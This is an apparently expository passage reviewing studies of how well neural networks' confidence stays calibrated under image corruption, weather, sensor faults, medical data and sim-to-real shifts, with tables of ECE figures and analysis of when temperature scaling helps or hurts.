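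This seems to conflict with the 2019 result that good calibration on clean images did not guarantee good calibration on corrupted ones, but the two studies compared different things. Ovadia and colleagues applied several correction methods to one architecture at a time, and a correction can work on clean images but not on corrupted ones. Minderer and colleagues compared whole families of networks, and the differences between families persisted after each received the same correction.

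### What size and pretraining fail to explain

The newer families were larger and had been trained on more images, either of which could have explained their better calibration. Minderer and colleagues tested both explanations.

Within most families, larger models had slightly higher ECE on clean images, but they were also more accurate. At any given accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models, and changing a BiT model's size did not close the gap. Under strong corruption, the larger models in most families had lower calibration error, especially after temperature scaling.

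BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images were more accurate with more data, but the amount of data had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, the smallest BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 when pretrained on the three datasets, from smallest to largest, and a larger model had 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. In a separate test with the amount of data held constant, longer pretraining lowered classification error and slightly raised ECE.

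Minderer and colleagues conclude that architecture is probably a major cause, since the two best families do not use convolutions. This argument by elimination does not rule out other causes. The families also differ in data augmentation and regularisation, and the study did not compare different architectures under an otherwise identical training recipe.

Small differences in ECE between networks of different accuracy need care as well. If a bin contains $n_i$ predictions, chance inflates its squared gap by an average of

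$$\frac{1}{n_i}\,\mathrm{Var}(C - A),$$

where $C$ is the confidence of a prediction in that bin and $A$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance is largest when accuracy is near 0.5, so less accurate networks usually get the larger inflation. For example, 40,000 images in 100 equal bins give 400 images per bin. Even for a perfectly calibrated network, chance alone would then produce an average gap of about 0.02 in a bin with an accuracy of 0.5, and about 0.009 in a bin with an accuracy of 0.95. With 15 bins, the first figure drops to about 0.008.

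Minderer and colleagues found that the number of bins alone determined whether more accurate temperature-scaled BiT models had higher or lower ECE. They therefore recommend looking at accuracy and calibration together. The differences between model families were much the same under the Brier score and NLL, which need no bins.

In practice, accuracy often mattered more than these small differences in ECE. Minderer and colleagues calculated costs for a system that can classify an image or hand it to a person, with one cost for each wrong answer and another for each image handed over. A large BiT model had an error rate about 8 percentage points lower than a small one, but an ECE 0.009 higher. The large model had the lower cost at every ratio of the two costs they tried, as long as the system handed over no more than 70 per cent of the images.

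### Networks that start out underconfident

Four years later, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner's *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) repeated the comparison with newer networks and found a different pattern. It used one published version of each of six architectures. The older generation was ResNet, ViT and Swin (a transformer that processes images at several scales), and the newer one was ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, while BEiT and EVA are transformers that learned partly by filling in hidden regions of images.

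The test sets were clean ImageNet, 95 sets from ImageNet-C (19 corruption types at five severities), ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. The researchers fitted all recalibration methods on a tenth of the clean validation images and removed the corrupted copies of those images from the tests.

On clean images, the three newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2 per cent and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8 per cent and 0.038 for ViT. Reliability diagrams showed that the newer networks were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77 per cent.

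As corruption grew, accuracy fell for all six networks. ECE rose with each step in severity for the three older networks but fell for the three newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, ECE also fell for the newer networks, by 0.022 to 0.037, and rose for the older ones, by 0.016 to 0.051. On the much harder ImageNet-A, calibration became far worse for the older networks but stayed about the same as on clean images for the newer ones.

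Hekler and colleagues say the clean-image result contradicts the 2021 study, in which newer networks were both more accurate and better calibrated. Their evidence is narrower, coming from six networks with one set of weights each. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because the appendix of the 2021 study describes a family of convolutional networks, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, that was underconfident on clean images and whose ECE improved under corruption. Minderer and colleagues treated this improvement as a side effect of the family's low confidence. After temperature scaling, its ECE rose with severity, as it did for every other family they tested.

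### How shift cancels underconfidence

The explanation in both studies is that accuracy usually falls faster than confidence under shift, which raises the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy). The gap therefore moves further from zero if it starts positive, but moves towards zero first if it starts negative.

The invented numbers below illustrate this for a network about as accurate and underconfident as ConvNeXt. For simplicity, we assume that all bins err in the same direction, so ECE is the size of the signed gap. For the last column, we also assume that recalibration on clean images adds 0.09 to the average confidence everywhere.

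| Images | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Mild corruption | 0.78 | 0.73 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Moderate corruption | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Severe corruption | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.08 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

From clean images to moderate corruption, ECE falls from 0.09 to 0, but only because the network is underconfident on clean images. Accuracy falls by 0.18 and confidence by only 0.09, which happens to close the initial gap between them. Under severe corruption, confidence again falls less than accuracy, and the network becomes overconfident.

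A falling ECE is therefore not evidence that confidence tracks accuracy. ECE under shift depends on both the signed gap on clean images and how fast that gap rises as shift increases. Only a slower rise makes a network's confidence more responsive to corruption, while a lower starting gap changes the level of corruption at which the network is best calibrated. This is why Minderer and colleagues describe underconfident models as "simply biased towards a high level of distribution shift".

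Hekler and colleagues also report that shift raised confidence relative to accuracy only slightly in the newer networks and much more in the older ones. After recalibration on clean images, which removes most of the difference in starting point, the newer networks still had lower ECE under severe shift. Their starting point therefore explains why their ECE fell, but not all of their advantage.

### Why recalibration can make matters worse

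On clean images, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. For an underconfident network, the fitted temperature is below 1, which raises confidence and removes the underconfidence that would otherwise offset some of the overconfidence caused by shift.

The effect is clearest in EVA. Compared with no correction, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. The study's three more flexible methods, which adjust confidence with more than one parameter, were also worse than no correction at these severities. Recalibration raised EVA's ECE even on ImageNet-V2, a fairly mild shift.

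The simplified model behind the table shows when this happens. Let $u$ be the network's underconfidence on clean images and $s$ the amount by which shift raises the signed gap. Without recalibration, ECE under shift is $|s - u|$. With recalibration it is $s$. Recalibration is therefore harmful when

$$s > |s - u|, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s > \frac{u}{2}.$$

The damage starts once the shift has cancelled half of the original underconfidence, well before the uncorrected network becomes overconfident. The damage then grows with the shift until it reaches $u$. This matches the growth in EVA's loss from severity 4 to severity 5.

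ResNet and ViT were overconfident before recalibration, so recalibrating them lowered their confidence, which still improved their calibration on both natural shifts. For ResNet, this agrees with the 2019 results. Recalibration had little effect on Swin on any of the data.

ConvNeXt fits the simple model less well. Recalibration helped it on ImageNet-V2 and hurt it on ImageNet-A, as one would expect from a mild and a severe shift. But Hekler and colleagues describe the uncorrected ConvNeXt as still underconfident on ImageNet-A, with an ECE only slightly below its clean value, so adding the same small amount to every confidence should have helped. Recalibration may have hurt because temperature scaling changes middling confidences more than those near 1, and hard images produce many middling confidences. It may also have hurt because some bins were overconfident even though most were not.

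Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling for applications that need reliable confidence. That is reasonable if most images will resemble ImageNet or ImageNet-V2, but their results on ImageNet-A count against it for severe shift. Without temperature scaling, however, a system that passes low-confidence images to a person would send many that the network had classified correctly. They suggest that such caution may be welcome in medicine, though this depends on how much time doctors have to review the extra images.

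### Label smoothing and other possible causes

One training technique that can produce underconfidence is label smoothing. Normally the training target is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. Label smoothing moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, so the target for the true class becomes

$$1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

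With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, this is 0.9001. A network that matched its targets exactly would give about 90 per cent confidence even to images it always classifies correctly.

Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 networks on ImageNet with different amounts of label smoothing and measured their calibration on ImageNet-C. Without recalibration, some smoothing always gave the best calibration, and the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Smoothing had lowered confidence overall without making it track accuracy any better. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only family in their study that used label smoothing, which may explain why it alone was strongly underconfident.

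Given this experiment, label smoothing is a plausible cause of the pattern in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, but Hekler and colleagues did not test this explanation. They list architecture, the size and variety of the pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation as possible causes, and say that separating their effects would require large-scale training experiments.

The study's choice of networks weakens some of these explanations. Architecture alone is unlikely to be the common cause, because ConvNeXt is convolutional and the other two are transformers. Pretraining on hidden image regions is also unlikely, because not all three networks used it. The amount of pretraining data seems insufficient as an explanation too, since the study's ViT learned from essentially the same full ImageNet collection as the newer networks and was still overconfident. The most likely remaining explanation is some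 detail of training or fine-tuning, such as label smoothing.

### Medical images reverse part of the pattern

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four medical datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | benign or malignant |
| Children's chest X-rays | 5,586 | pneumonia or not |
| Photographs of skin lesions | 10,015 | seven types of lesion |
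| Retinal scans | 109,309 | four classes |

The researchers first trained only a new final layer and then the whole network, with smaller steps for the early layers. On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. This is the opposite of what the 2021 study suggested about convolutions. They propose that local filters suit medical images, which often differ only in small details, but they did not test this explanation. The result on the smallest dataset is weak evidence, because an ECE computed on part of 780 images is very noisy.

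Recalibration was also less dependable than on ImageNet. It worked well for skin lesions and less well for the other three tasks. Temperature scaling and a close variant of it were the most reliable methods, rather than the flexible ones that had done best on ImageNet.

The shift test applied 15 artificial corruptions at five severities to the skin images. Some were general, such as noise and blur, and others imitated flaws in clinical photographs, such as black corners or printed characters. This time ECE rose with classification error for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's ECE rose least, and ConvNeXt's remained the lowest overall.

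The same architectures thus behaved differently after researchers fine-tuned them on another kind of image. Hekler and colleagues infer that the falling ECE on ImageNet came from the training, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar data, and not from the architecture. The experiment gives better evidence against the architecture as the cause than for the training, because the medical versions also had a different fine-tuning recipe, fewer classes and much less data. Whatever the cause, calibration on ImageNet-C is a poor guide for hospitals to how well a network will be calibrated after fine-tuning on medical images.

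Prompt tuning, another way of adapting a pretrained model, can also change its calibration. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) adjusted the text prompts that CLIP uses to represent classes. Ordinary versions of prompt tuning made CLIP underconfident on the classes in the tuning data and overconfident on other classes.

### Vision-language models on degraded photographs

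Many recent systems answer questions about images in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Users can measure the confidence of these vision-language models in at least two ways. They can ask the model to include a number in its answer, such as "90 out of 100", or use a program to read the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or word fragments) it produced. Commercial services do not always provide these probabilities.

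*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares the two measures in Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, two open models with about two billion parameters each. Ferdous tested both models on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers, and degraded the photographs in six ways that imitate phone cameras (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and low resolution) at three severities. Including the clean images, this gave 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model.

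Qwen2-VL was 99 per cent accurate on clean photographs and at least 87 per cent accurate in every other condition except the strongest low light, where its accuracy fell to 22 per cent, about the same as guessing. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout. In the strongest low light, average stated confidence was only 0.029 lower than on clean photographs and average token probability was 0.057 lower, so ECE was 0.650 for stated confidence and 0.606 for token probability.

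Ferdous also fitted a temperature of 0.5 to the stated confidence on clean photographs and then kept it fixed. The results are a real example of the cushion effect:

| Photographs | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| Weak glare | 0.98 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Medium glare | 0.93 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| Strong glare | 0.87 | 0.055 | 0.116 |
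| Strongest low light | 0.22 | 0.650 | 0.756 |

As glare increased, ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.055 even though accuracy dropped by 12 points. Confidence barely changed, and because it had been about 0.09 too low on clean photographs, the drop in accuracy brought the two closer together. Recalibration raised a confidence of 0.90 to about 0.99, which was right for clean images but too high for strong glare. Ferdous says recalibration failed in low light because rescaling a nearly constant number cannot add information. That is true, but ECE got worse because recalibration raised confidence that was already far too high.

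Ferdous prefers another measure, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Qwen2-VL's token probabilities scored between 0.82 and 0.99 except in the strongest low light, although the abstract gives the range as 0.92 to 0.99. Stated confidence often scored close to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

These scores are based on very few errors. Ferdous calls the difference statistically robust in four conditions, including clean photographs, but the model got only one of 100 photographs wrong in each, so the score depends only on where that one answer ranked. The evidence is stronger for heavy motion blur and very low resolution, where the model made seven and eight errors. Token probabilities scored 0.96 and 0.95 in those conditions, compared with 0.57 and 0.50 for stated confidence.

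In the strongest low light, where most answers were wrong, token probabilities lost their advantage over stated confidence. They scored 0.62, with a 95 per cent interval that included chance, while stated confidence scored 0.68. In the same condition, SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97 to 42 per cent, but its average token probability fell only from 0.935 to 0.838. Its AUROC was 0.54. SmolVLM stated a confidence in only one of 15 trial attempts. Ferdous recommends token probabilities for moderate damage, together with a separate check that rejects very dark images before they reach the model.

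Token probabilities are not always so useful, even on undamaged images. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) tested a compressed seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 general questions about photographs. Its average token confidence was 0.999 but its accuracy was 55.6 per cent, giving an ECE of 0.443. SmolVLM2, with 500 million parameters, was overconfident on the same questions (ECE 0.228) but strongly underconfident when it wrote captions (ECE 0.431). The caption result is less certain, because long captions contain more improbable words and Erol counted a caption as correct if it shared one content word with the reference.

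Erol concludes that the larger model's confidence on the questions contains no information about which answers are right, but the measurements do not quite establish this. All 2,000 answers fell into the top confidence bin, yet the wrong ones could still have had slightly lower confidence than the right ones, and Erol did not compute an AUROC to check. The two studies may therefore be compatible, since a confidence signal can rank answers well and still be far too high. Erol also blurred 100 photographs that both models had answered correctly, and each model then got 97 right. This test measured only accuracy, so it cannot show how blur affects calibration.

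Stated confidence may respond so little to image damage because it depends only weakly on the model's own analysis of the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the analysis that an eight-billion-parameter model writes before stating its confidence. The model's confidence in what it saw hardly changed in about 64 to 73 per cent of cases, and in 70 to 79 per cent after training meant to improve calibration. These tests did not use degraded images, so the link to the low-light failure remains a guess.

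Larger models have shown a similar problem. Ferdous cites a 2025 test of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images degraded by noise, blur and compression. ECE rose with severity, and the models' stated confidence remained too high. The models that declined to answer more often were better calibrated, but a multiple-choice test does not allow them to decline. All three models are now old, and neither that test nor the small 2026 studies can show how the largest current models behave on degraded photographs.

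## Weather, sensors, scanners and new locations

Most of the results so far concern photographs that researchers damaged on purpose. Systems in cars, satellites, hospitals and robots use other kinds of data, and their conditions change in other ways, such as when snow falls, a sensor fails or an operator moves the system to another country. Five studies measured calibration under such changes. Two used real images of the new conditions, and three simulated them.

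### Streets in another country and in bad weather

Driving systems often use semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road, person or sky to every pixel of an image. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) tested segmentation networks under real shifts. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, a set of daytime street scenes from 50 European cities in mostly good weather, then run unchanged on two other sets of photographs. IDD comes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts, and ACDC shows streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The researchers scored only the 19 classes that Cityscapes defines, which exclude rickshaws, for example.

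The study compared older ResNet-based networks with ConvNeXt and three transformer designs (SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer). It measured accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, intersection over union is the area where prediction and label agree divided by the area that either covers, and mIoU is the average over the classes.

All the newer networks were more robust than the ResNets. Between Cityscapes and ACDC, the error (100 minus mIoU) roughly doubled for the newer networks and tripled for the ResNets. No family was clearly better calibrated, however. ECE was below about 0.02 on Cityscapes, roughly 0.03 to 0.07 on IDD and 0.16 to 0.22 on ACDC. De Jorge and colleagues describe the rise from Cityscapes to ACDC as 40-fold. That factor is large partly because they divide by the ECE of the best-calibrated network on Cityscapes, which works out at about 0.005.

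So the more robust segmenters were not better calibrated, whereas Minderer and colleagues had found that more robust classifiers were. The choice of measure is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because three ways of computing calibration error, one of them without bins, led to similar conclusions. Training may matter more, since every network had learned segmentation from images of the same European streets in fair weather. The medical results of Hekler and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning on a new task can undo a calibration pattern seen on ImageNet.

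Temperature scaling fitted on Cityscapes improved calibration on Cityscapes but brought only small relative gains on the other two datasets. One reason is that no single temperature suits all of ACDC. Even temperatures fitted on ACDC images left ECE between roughly 0.06 and 0.12 on other ACDC images.

Local temperature scaling worked better. It uses a small extra network to predict a separate temperature for each pixel from the image and the logits. Although this network was trained only on Cityscapes, it clearly reduced ECE on ACDC, and for some segmenters it did better than a single temperature fitted on ACDC itself. On Cityscapes, ordinary temperature scaling remained the best choice. Sorting the calibration images into 16 clusters, each with its own temperature, helped little unless the clusters included images from the new conditions.

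De Jorge and colleagues then tested how well confidence separated correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones. The ResNets did better than the newer networks on Cityscapes but worse on ACDC, where local temperature scaling improved the result. The researchers also used average confidence to tell IDD and ACDC images apart from Cityscapes images. A small ResNet-18, one of the less robust networks, did best. A more robust network that still segments a snowy street fairly well should lose less confidence on it, which would make the image harder to tell apart from Cityscapes images.

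### Lidar under weather and sensor faults

Many vehicles also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. A segmentation network then assigns a class to each point. In *Calib3D*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 28 such networks on ten datasets and found many of them poorly calibrated even without shift. To test the effect of shift, they trained MinkUNet on normal scans and ran it on corrupted copies of two driving datasets. The table gives its ECE before recalibration.

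| Condition | nuScenes | SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| Fog | 0.055 | 0.127 |
| Snow | 0.138 | 0.071 |
| Wet ground | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| Motion blur | 0.095 | 0.113 |
| Crosstalk (interference between sensors) | 0.136 | 0.049 |
| Missing beams | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| Incomplete echo (lost reflections) | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| Change of sensor | 0.043 | 0.032 |

Weather conditions differed widely in their effect on calibration. Snow was the worst condition on nuScenes and fog on SemanticKITTI, while wet ground had almost no effect on either. The effect of a fault may be easier to predict from what it does to the points than from whether weather caused it. Snow, fog, crosstalk and motion blur, which add false points or displace real ones, caused all the large increases in ECE. Wet ground, missing beams and incomplete echoes mainly remove points, and none of them raised ECE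 by more than about 0.005.

Averaged over the eight faults, temperature scaling lowered ECE only from 0.068 to 0.066 on nuScenes and from 0.061 to 0.060 on SemanticKITTI. Kong and colleagues found that accuracy drops for points far from the car without a matching drop in confidence, so they propose raising the temperature with distance, and raising it further for predictions with high entropy. This brought the averages down to 0.056 and 0.050. An older method that treats high-entropy predictions separately but ignores distance reached 0.057 and 0.052, so distance probably accounts for little of the gain. However, the older method changes some predictions at random, which lowers accuracy. Under crosstalk on nuScenes, even the new method left an ECE of 0.097.

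These shift results come from one network and simulated faults. Kong and colleagues also tested MinkUNet on scans from real bad weather, where its ECE was 0.053, but they trained it on scans from the same collection, so that figure does not measure a shift. *Invascal* (2026) proposes a newer calibration method for lidar and evaluates it on suburban, urban and rainy rural recordings.

### Satellite images under cloud, blur and noise

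People who classify satellite images often download a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. They freeze its weights and train only a small classifier on its features. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) searched 152 papers on encoders for satellite data and found none that reported a calibration metric such as ECE or the Brier score.

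The researchers then measured calibration for 16 frozen encoders. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random features. For each encoder, they trained the same kind of linear classifier on each of four datasets. They simulated sensor noise, motion blur, and cloud with its shadows, each at five severities. Cloud covered about a fifth of the image at severity 1 and all of it at severity 5.

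| Condition | Mean accuracy, all 16 | Mean ECE, satellite encoders | Mean ECE, photograph encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

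ECE rose as accuracy fell, and nearly all of the calibration error came from overconfidence. Under complete cloud cover, a calibrated classifier would have had an average confidence of about 0.15.

The two groups of encoders were about equally accurate and well calibrated on clean images. The satellite encoders had the higher mean ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption type and severity, although their accuracy was only slightly lower. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' features are too rigid. Satellite encoders averaged about 0.82 and photograph encoders 0.61 on a similarity score where 1 means that corruption left the arrangement of the features unchanged. If the features barely change, the classifier receives nearly the same input and gives nearly the same confidence, even though the features have lost the information it needs.

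The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Rigid features were associated with a larger rise in ECE in all 15 conditions, but the typical rank correlation was only 0.39, and the correlation was significant at the conventional level in six. Panopticon, a satellite encoder, had rigid features but made the fewest confident errors on strongly displaced features. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture and size, and pretraining on photographs usually includes blurred and recoloured copies, which could have prepared the encoders trained on them for some of the test.

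### Why the best encoder on clean images may not stay the best

Because encoders are mostly chosen by their results on clean images, Lehmann and colleagues checked how well such a ranking predicts the ranking under corruption. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which takes every pair of encoders and compares the two rankings:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

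A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means half the pairs have switched order, and negative values mean more than half have. Sixteen encoders make 120 pairs.

| Ranking used as a guide | Ranking to predict | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy, cloud severity 3 | 0.39 |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy, noise severity 3 | 0.05 |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy, noise severity 5 | −0.13 |
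| Clean accuracy | ECE, cloud severity 3 | 0.27 |
| Clean ECE | ECE, cloud severity 3 | 0.07 |
| Clean ECE | ECE, cloud severity 5 | 0.04 |
| ECE, cloud severity 3 | ECE, cloud severity 5 | 0.72 |

Under moderate cloud, about 70 per cent of pairs of encoders kept their order on accuracy, but only about 54 per cent did on ECE, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement with the clean ranking declined with severity for all three corruption types, but at different rates. For accuracy, $\tau$ stayed near 0.4 up to middle severities under cloud and motion blur, whereas under sensor noise the clean ranking was already lost by severity 3. With only 16 encoders, each value is uncertain, so the repeated decline is better evidence than any single number.

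The same happened on five segmentation datasets, where the researchers applied only blur and noise. Under noise, $\tau$ for the ECE ranking fell from about 0.57 at severity 1 to about 0.05 by severity 3. It fell almost as far for the mIoU ranking, so unstable rankings are not unique to calibration.

The best-calibrated encoder also varies with the type of corruption. Swin-Tiny, a small transformer trained on photographs, had the lowest ECE under cloud from severity 2 onward. At severity 3, its ECE was 0.09, while every other encoder's was above 0.2. Its ECE was also 0.09 under motion blur of the same severity, but ViT-L/16 reached 0.04 and several others did about as well as Swin-Tiny.

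On clean images, Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of all 16, at 0.064. The cushion effect probably explains part of this reversal. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised Swin-Tiny's ECE under severity-3 cloud by 0.069, which suggests it had been underconfident. With that increase, it would still have had the lowest ECE at that severity, at about 0.16, so underconfidence does not fully explain its lead.

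Sampling noise is a simpler explanation for why clean ECE was such a poor guide. All 16 values lay between 0.020 and 0.064, and three of the four test sets contain only about 1,000 images. With that few images, a perfectly calibrated classifier can have an ECE of around 0.02 by chance. The differences behind the clean ranking might therefore reverse on another sample of test images. A second experiment by Lehmann and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared classifiers trained on 1 per cent and 75 per cent of the data, without any corruption, and found a $\tau$ of 0.75 for accuracy but only 0.28 for ECE.

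The encoders differ much more under heavy corruption, and their ranking is correspondingly steadier, with a $\tau$ of 0.72 between cloud severities 3 and 5. For choosing an encoder for cloudy regions, a test on moderately cloudy images would be more informative than any result on clear ones.

### Three attempted remedies for the satellite encoders

Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature for each encoder and dataset on 400 clean images. Under severity-3 cloud, scaling by these temperatures raised the mean ECE of the satellite encoders from 0.400 to 0.403 and that of the photograph encoders from 0.241 to 0.251. The effect varied between encoders. Scaling lowered the ECE of Prithvi, a satellite encoder, by 0.066 and raised Swin-Tiny's by almost exactly the same amount.

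Averaging five linear classifiers trained from different random starts lowered ECE under severity-3 cloud by about 0.02 on average across the 15 pretrained encoders. The largest gain was 0.093, for a satellite encoder called OLMo-Base, and four encoders got slightly worse. For Prithvi, the ensemble helped at severity 3 but hurt at severity 5. This is a weaker test of ensembles than the one by Ovadia and colleagues, which combined complete networks. Here all five classifiers share the same frozen features, so their predictions on a cloudy image can differ much less. The five classifiers also used a different training algorithm from the single classifier, which may account for some of the change.

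The third remedy replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that averages over many possible functions from features to classes. Under heavy cloud, it roughly halved the signed gap at similar accuracy. But on clean images it raised ECE from about 0.036 to 0.108, and it needed considerable tuning to fit reliably.

A uniform drop in confidence cannot fully explain the improvement under cloud. On clean images, the change in ECE implies that average confidence shifted by at most about 0.14 relative to accuracy, while under complete cloud the signed gap between the two shrank by roughly 0.25. The Gaussian process therefore seems to respond somewhat more to corruption, but users would get worse calibration in clear weather.

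For the linear classifiers, discarding the least confident tenth of predictions raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as corruption grew.

### Medical images, where ranking and calibration fail separately

A medical classifier can keep sorting patients correctly while its probabilities go wrong. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Bench*, measured both kinds of loss. They took 15 frozen encoders, some general and some medical, and trained linear classifiers on three datasets:

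- ISIC, with close-up images of skin lesions in eight classes
- APTOS, with retinal photographs in five grades of eye disease
- CheXpert, with chest X-rays and 14 labels that can apply together

Two encoders made only for chest X-rays did not run on the retinal images, which left 43 combinations of encoder and dataset. The researchers degraded the images with blur, JPEG compression, low contrast, a narrower field of view and a type of noise found in MRI scans.

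They measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a random image with a condition gets a higher score for it than a random image without it. Across the 43 combinations, the loss of AUROC and the loss of calibration correlated at $r = 0.63$. One loss therefore accounts for only about 40 per cent of the variation in the other, so a hospital that checks only AUROC could miss a loss of calibration.

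Calibration worsened most for LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, on the retinal images, where its ECE rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 under the most harmful corruption. On skin lesions, MedGemma and MedSigLIP still discriminated well, but their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094, respectively. Calibration was most stable on chest X-rays, where no encoder's ECE rose by more than 0.038.

That stability may be partly due to how Lin and colleagues calculated the error. On the other two datasets they used ordinary ECE, but on CheXpert they averaged it over 14 yes-or-no labels. When most patients don't have a given condition, a low probability for it stays roughly correct even if the image has become useless. The result is therefore weak evidence that chest X-ray classifiers stay better calibrated than others.

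The study also tests a natural shift, from CheXpert to chest X-rays from another institution in the MIMIC-CXR collection, but reports only discrimination for it. Encoders with medical pretraining averaged an AUROC of 0.717 after the shift, while general ones averaged 0.540, close to chance. LLaVA-Med fell to 0.504 despite its medical training. Because discrimination and calibration were only moderately correlated under artificial corruption, these figures cannot replace a calibration test. Roschewitz and colleagues measured calibration under such shifts, using datasets that include changes of scanner and patient population.

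### A rescue robot that leaves the simulator

Developers often train search-and-rescue robots in simulation because real disaster sites are rare and dangerous. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) tested two networks for such a robot on 52 rendered images of a disaster arena and 72 photographs of the real arena.

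The first network classifies small patches of terrain as ground, grass, gravel or wood. Its accuracy fell from 0.604 in simulation to 0.581 in reality, and its ECE rose from 0.385 to 0.403. Because patches from the same image resemble each other, the researchers resampled whole images, which gave a 95 per cent interval for the rise in ECE of −0.022 to 0.059. The data therefore do not show whether the move to reality made calibration worse. Treating every patch as independent gives a narrower interval of 0.005 to 0.032.

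Most of the calibration error was already present in simulation. Because the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have been about 0.99 on simulated images and 0.98 on real ones, so its ECE was close to its error rate on both. A temperature of 12, fitted on simulated images, reduced ECE on the real ones from 0.403 to 0.067. This worked because accuracy was nearly the same on both, so lowering confidence to match accuracy in simulation also brought it close to accuracy on real images.

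The other network, a version of the YOLO object detector, outlines objects and labels only the pixels inside its outlines. Its ECE fell from 0.448 in simulation to 0.035 on real images, but it labelled only 1 per cent of the real pixels, compared with 6 per cent of the simulated ones. On the few real pixels counted in the score, it was 98.5 per cent accurate and almost fully confident. The low ECE does not cover the other 99 per cent of the scene, so Argüello Ron and colleagues ask researchers to report the share of labelled pixels alongside ECE.

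Recalibrating YOLO with the temperature fitted in simulation, about 19, then made its calibration on real images much worse, raising its ECE to 0.642. Its average confidence must have fallen to about 0.34, even though it classified almost every pixel correctly.

The researchers also tried conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability. For the terrain network, the standard version returned all five possible outputs (the four terrains and a background class) for every patch, so its sets always contained the true class but were useless. A version that adjusts itself during use produced smaller sets, averaging 3.5 classes, which contained the true class 90.7 per cent of the time against a target of 90 per cent. But this version needs feedback after each prediction on whether the set contained the true class, which a robot in a collapsed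 building rarely gets.

### What carries over between natural and artificial shifts

Temperature scaling gave very different results in these studies, and the same mechanism explains most of them. The table compares ECE on the original data, under shift, and under shift with a temperature fitted on the original data.

| System and shift | Original data | Shifted | Shifted, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
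| Lidar network, mean of eight faults on nuScenes | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.066 |
| Satellite encoders, cloud severity 3 | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Photograph encoders, cloud severity 3 | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |
| Terrain network, simulation to reality | 0.385 | 0.403 | 0.067 |
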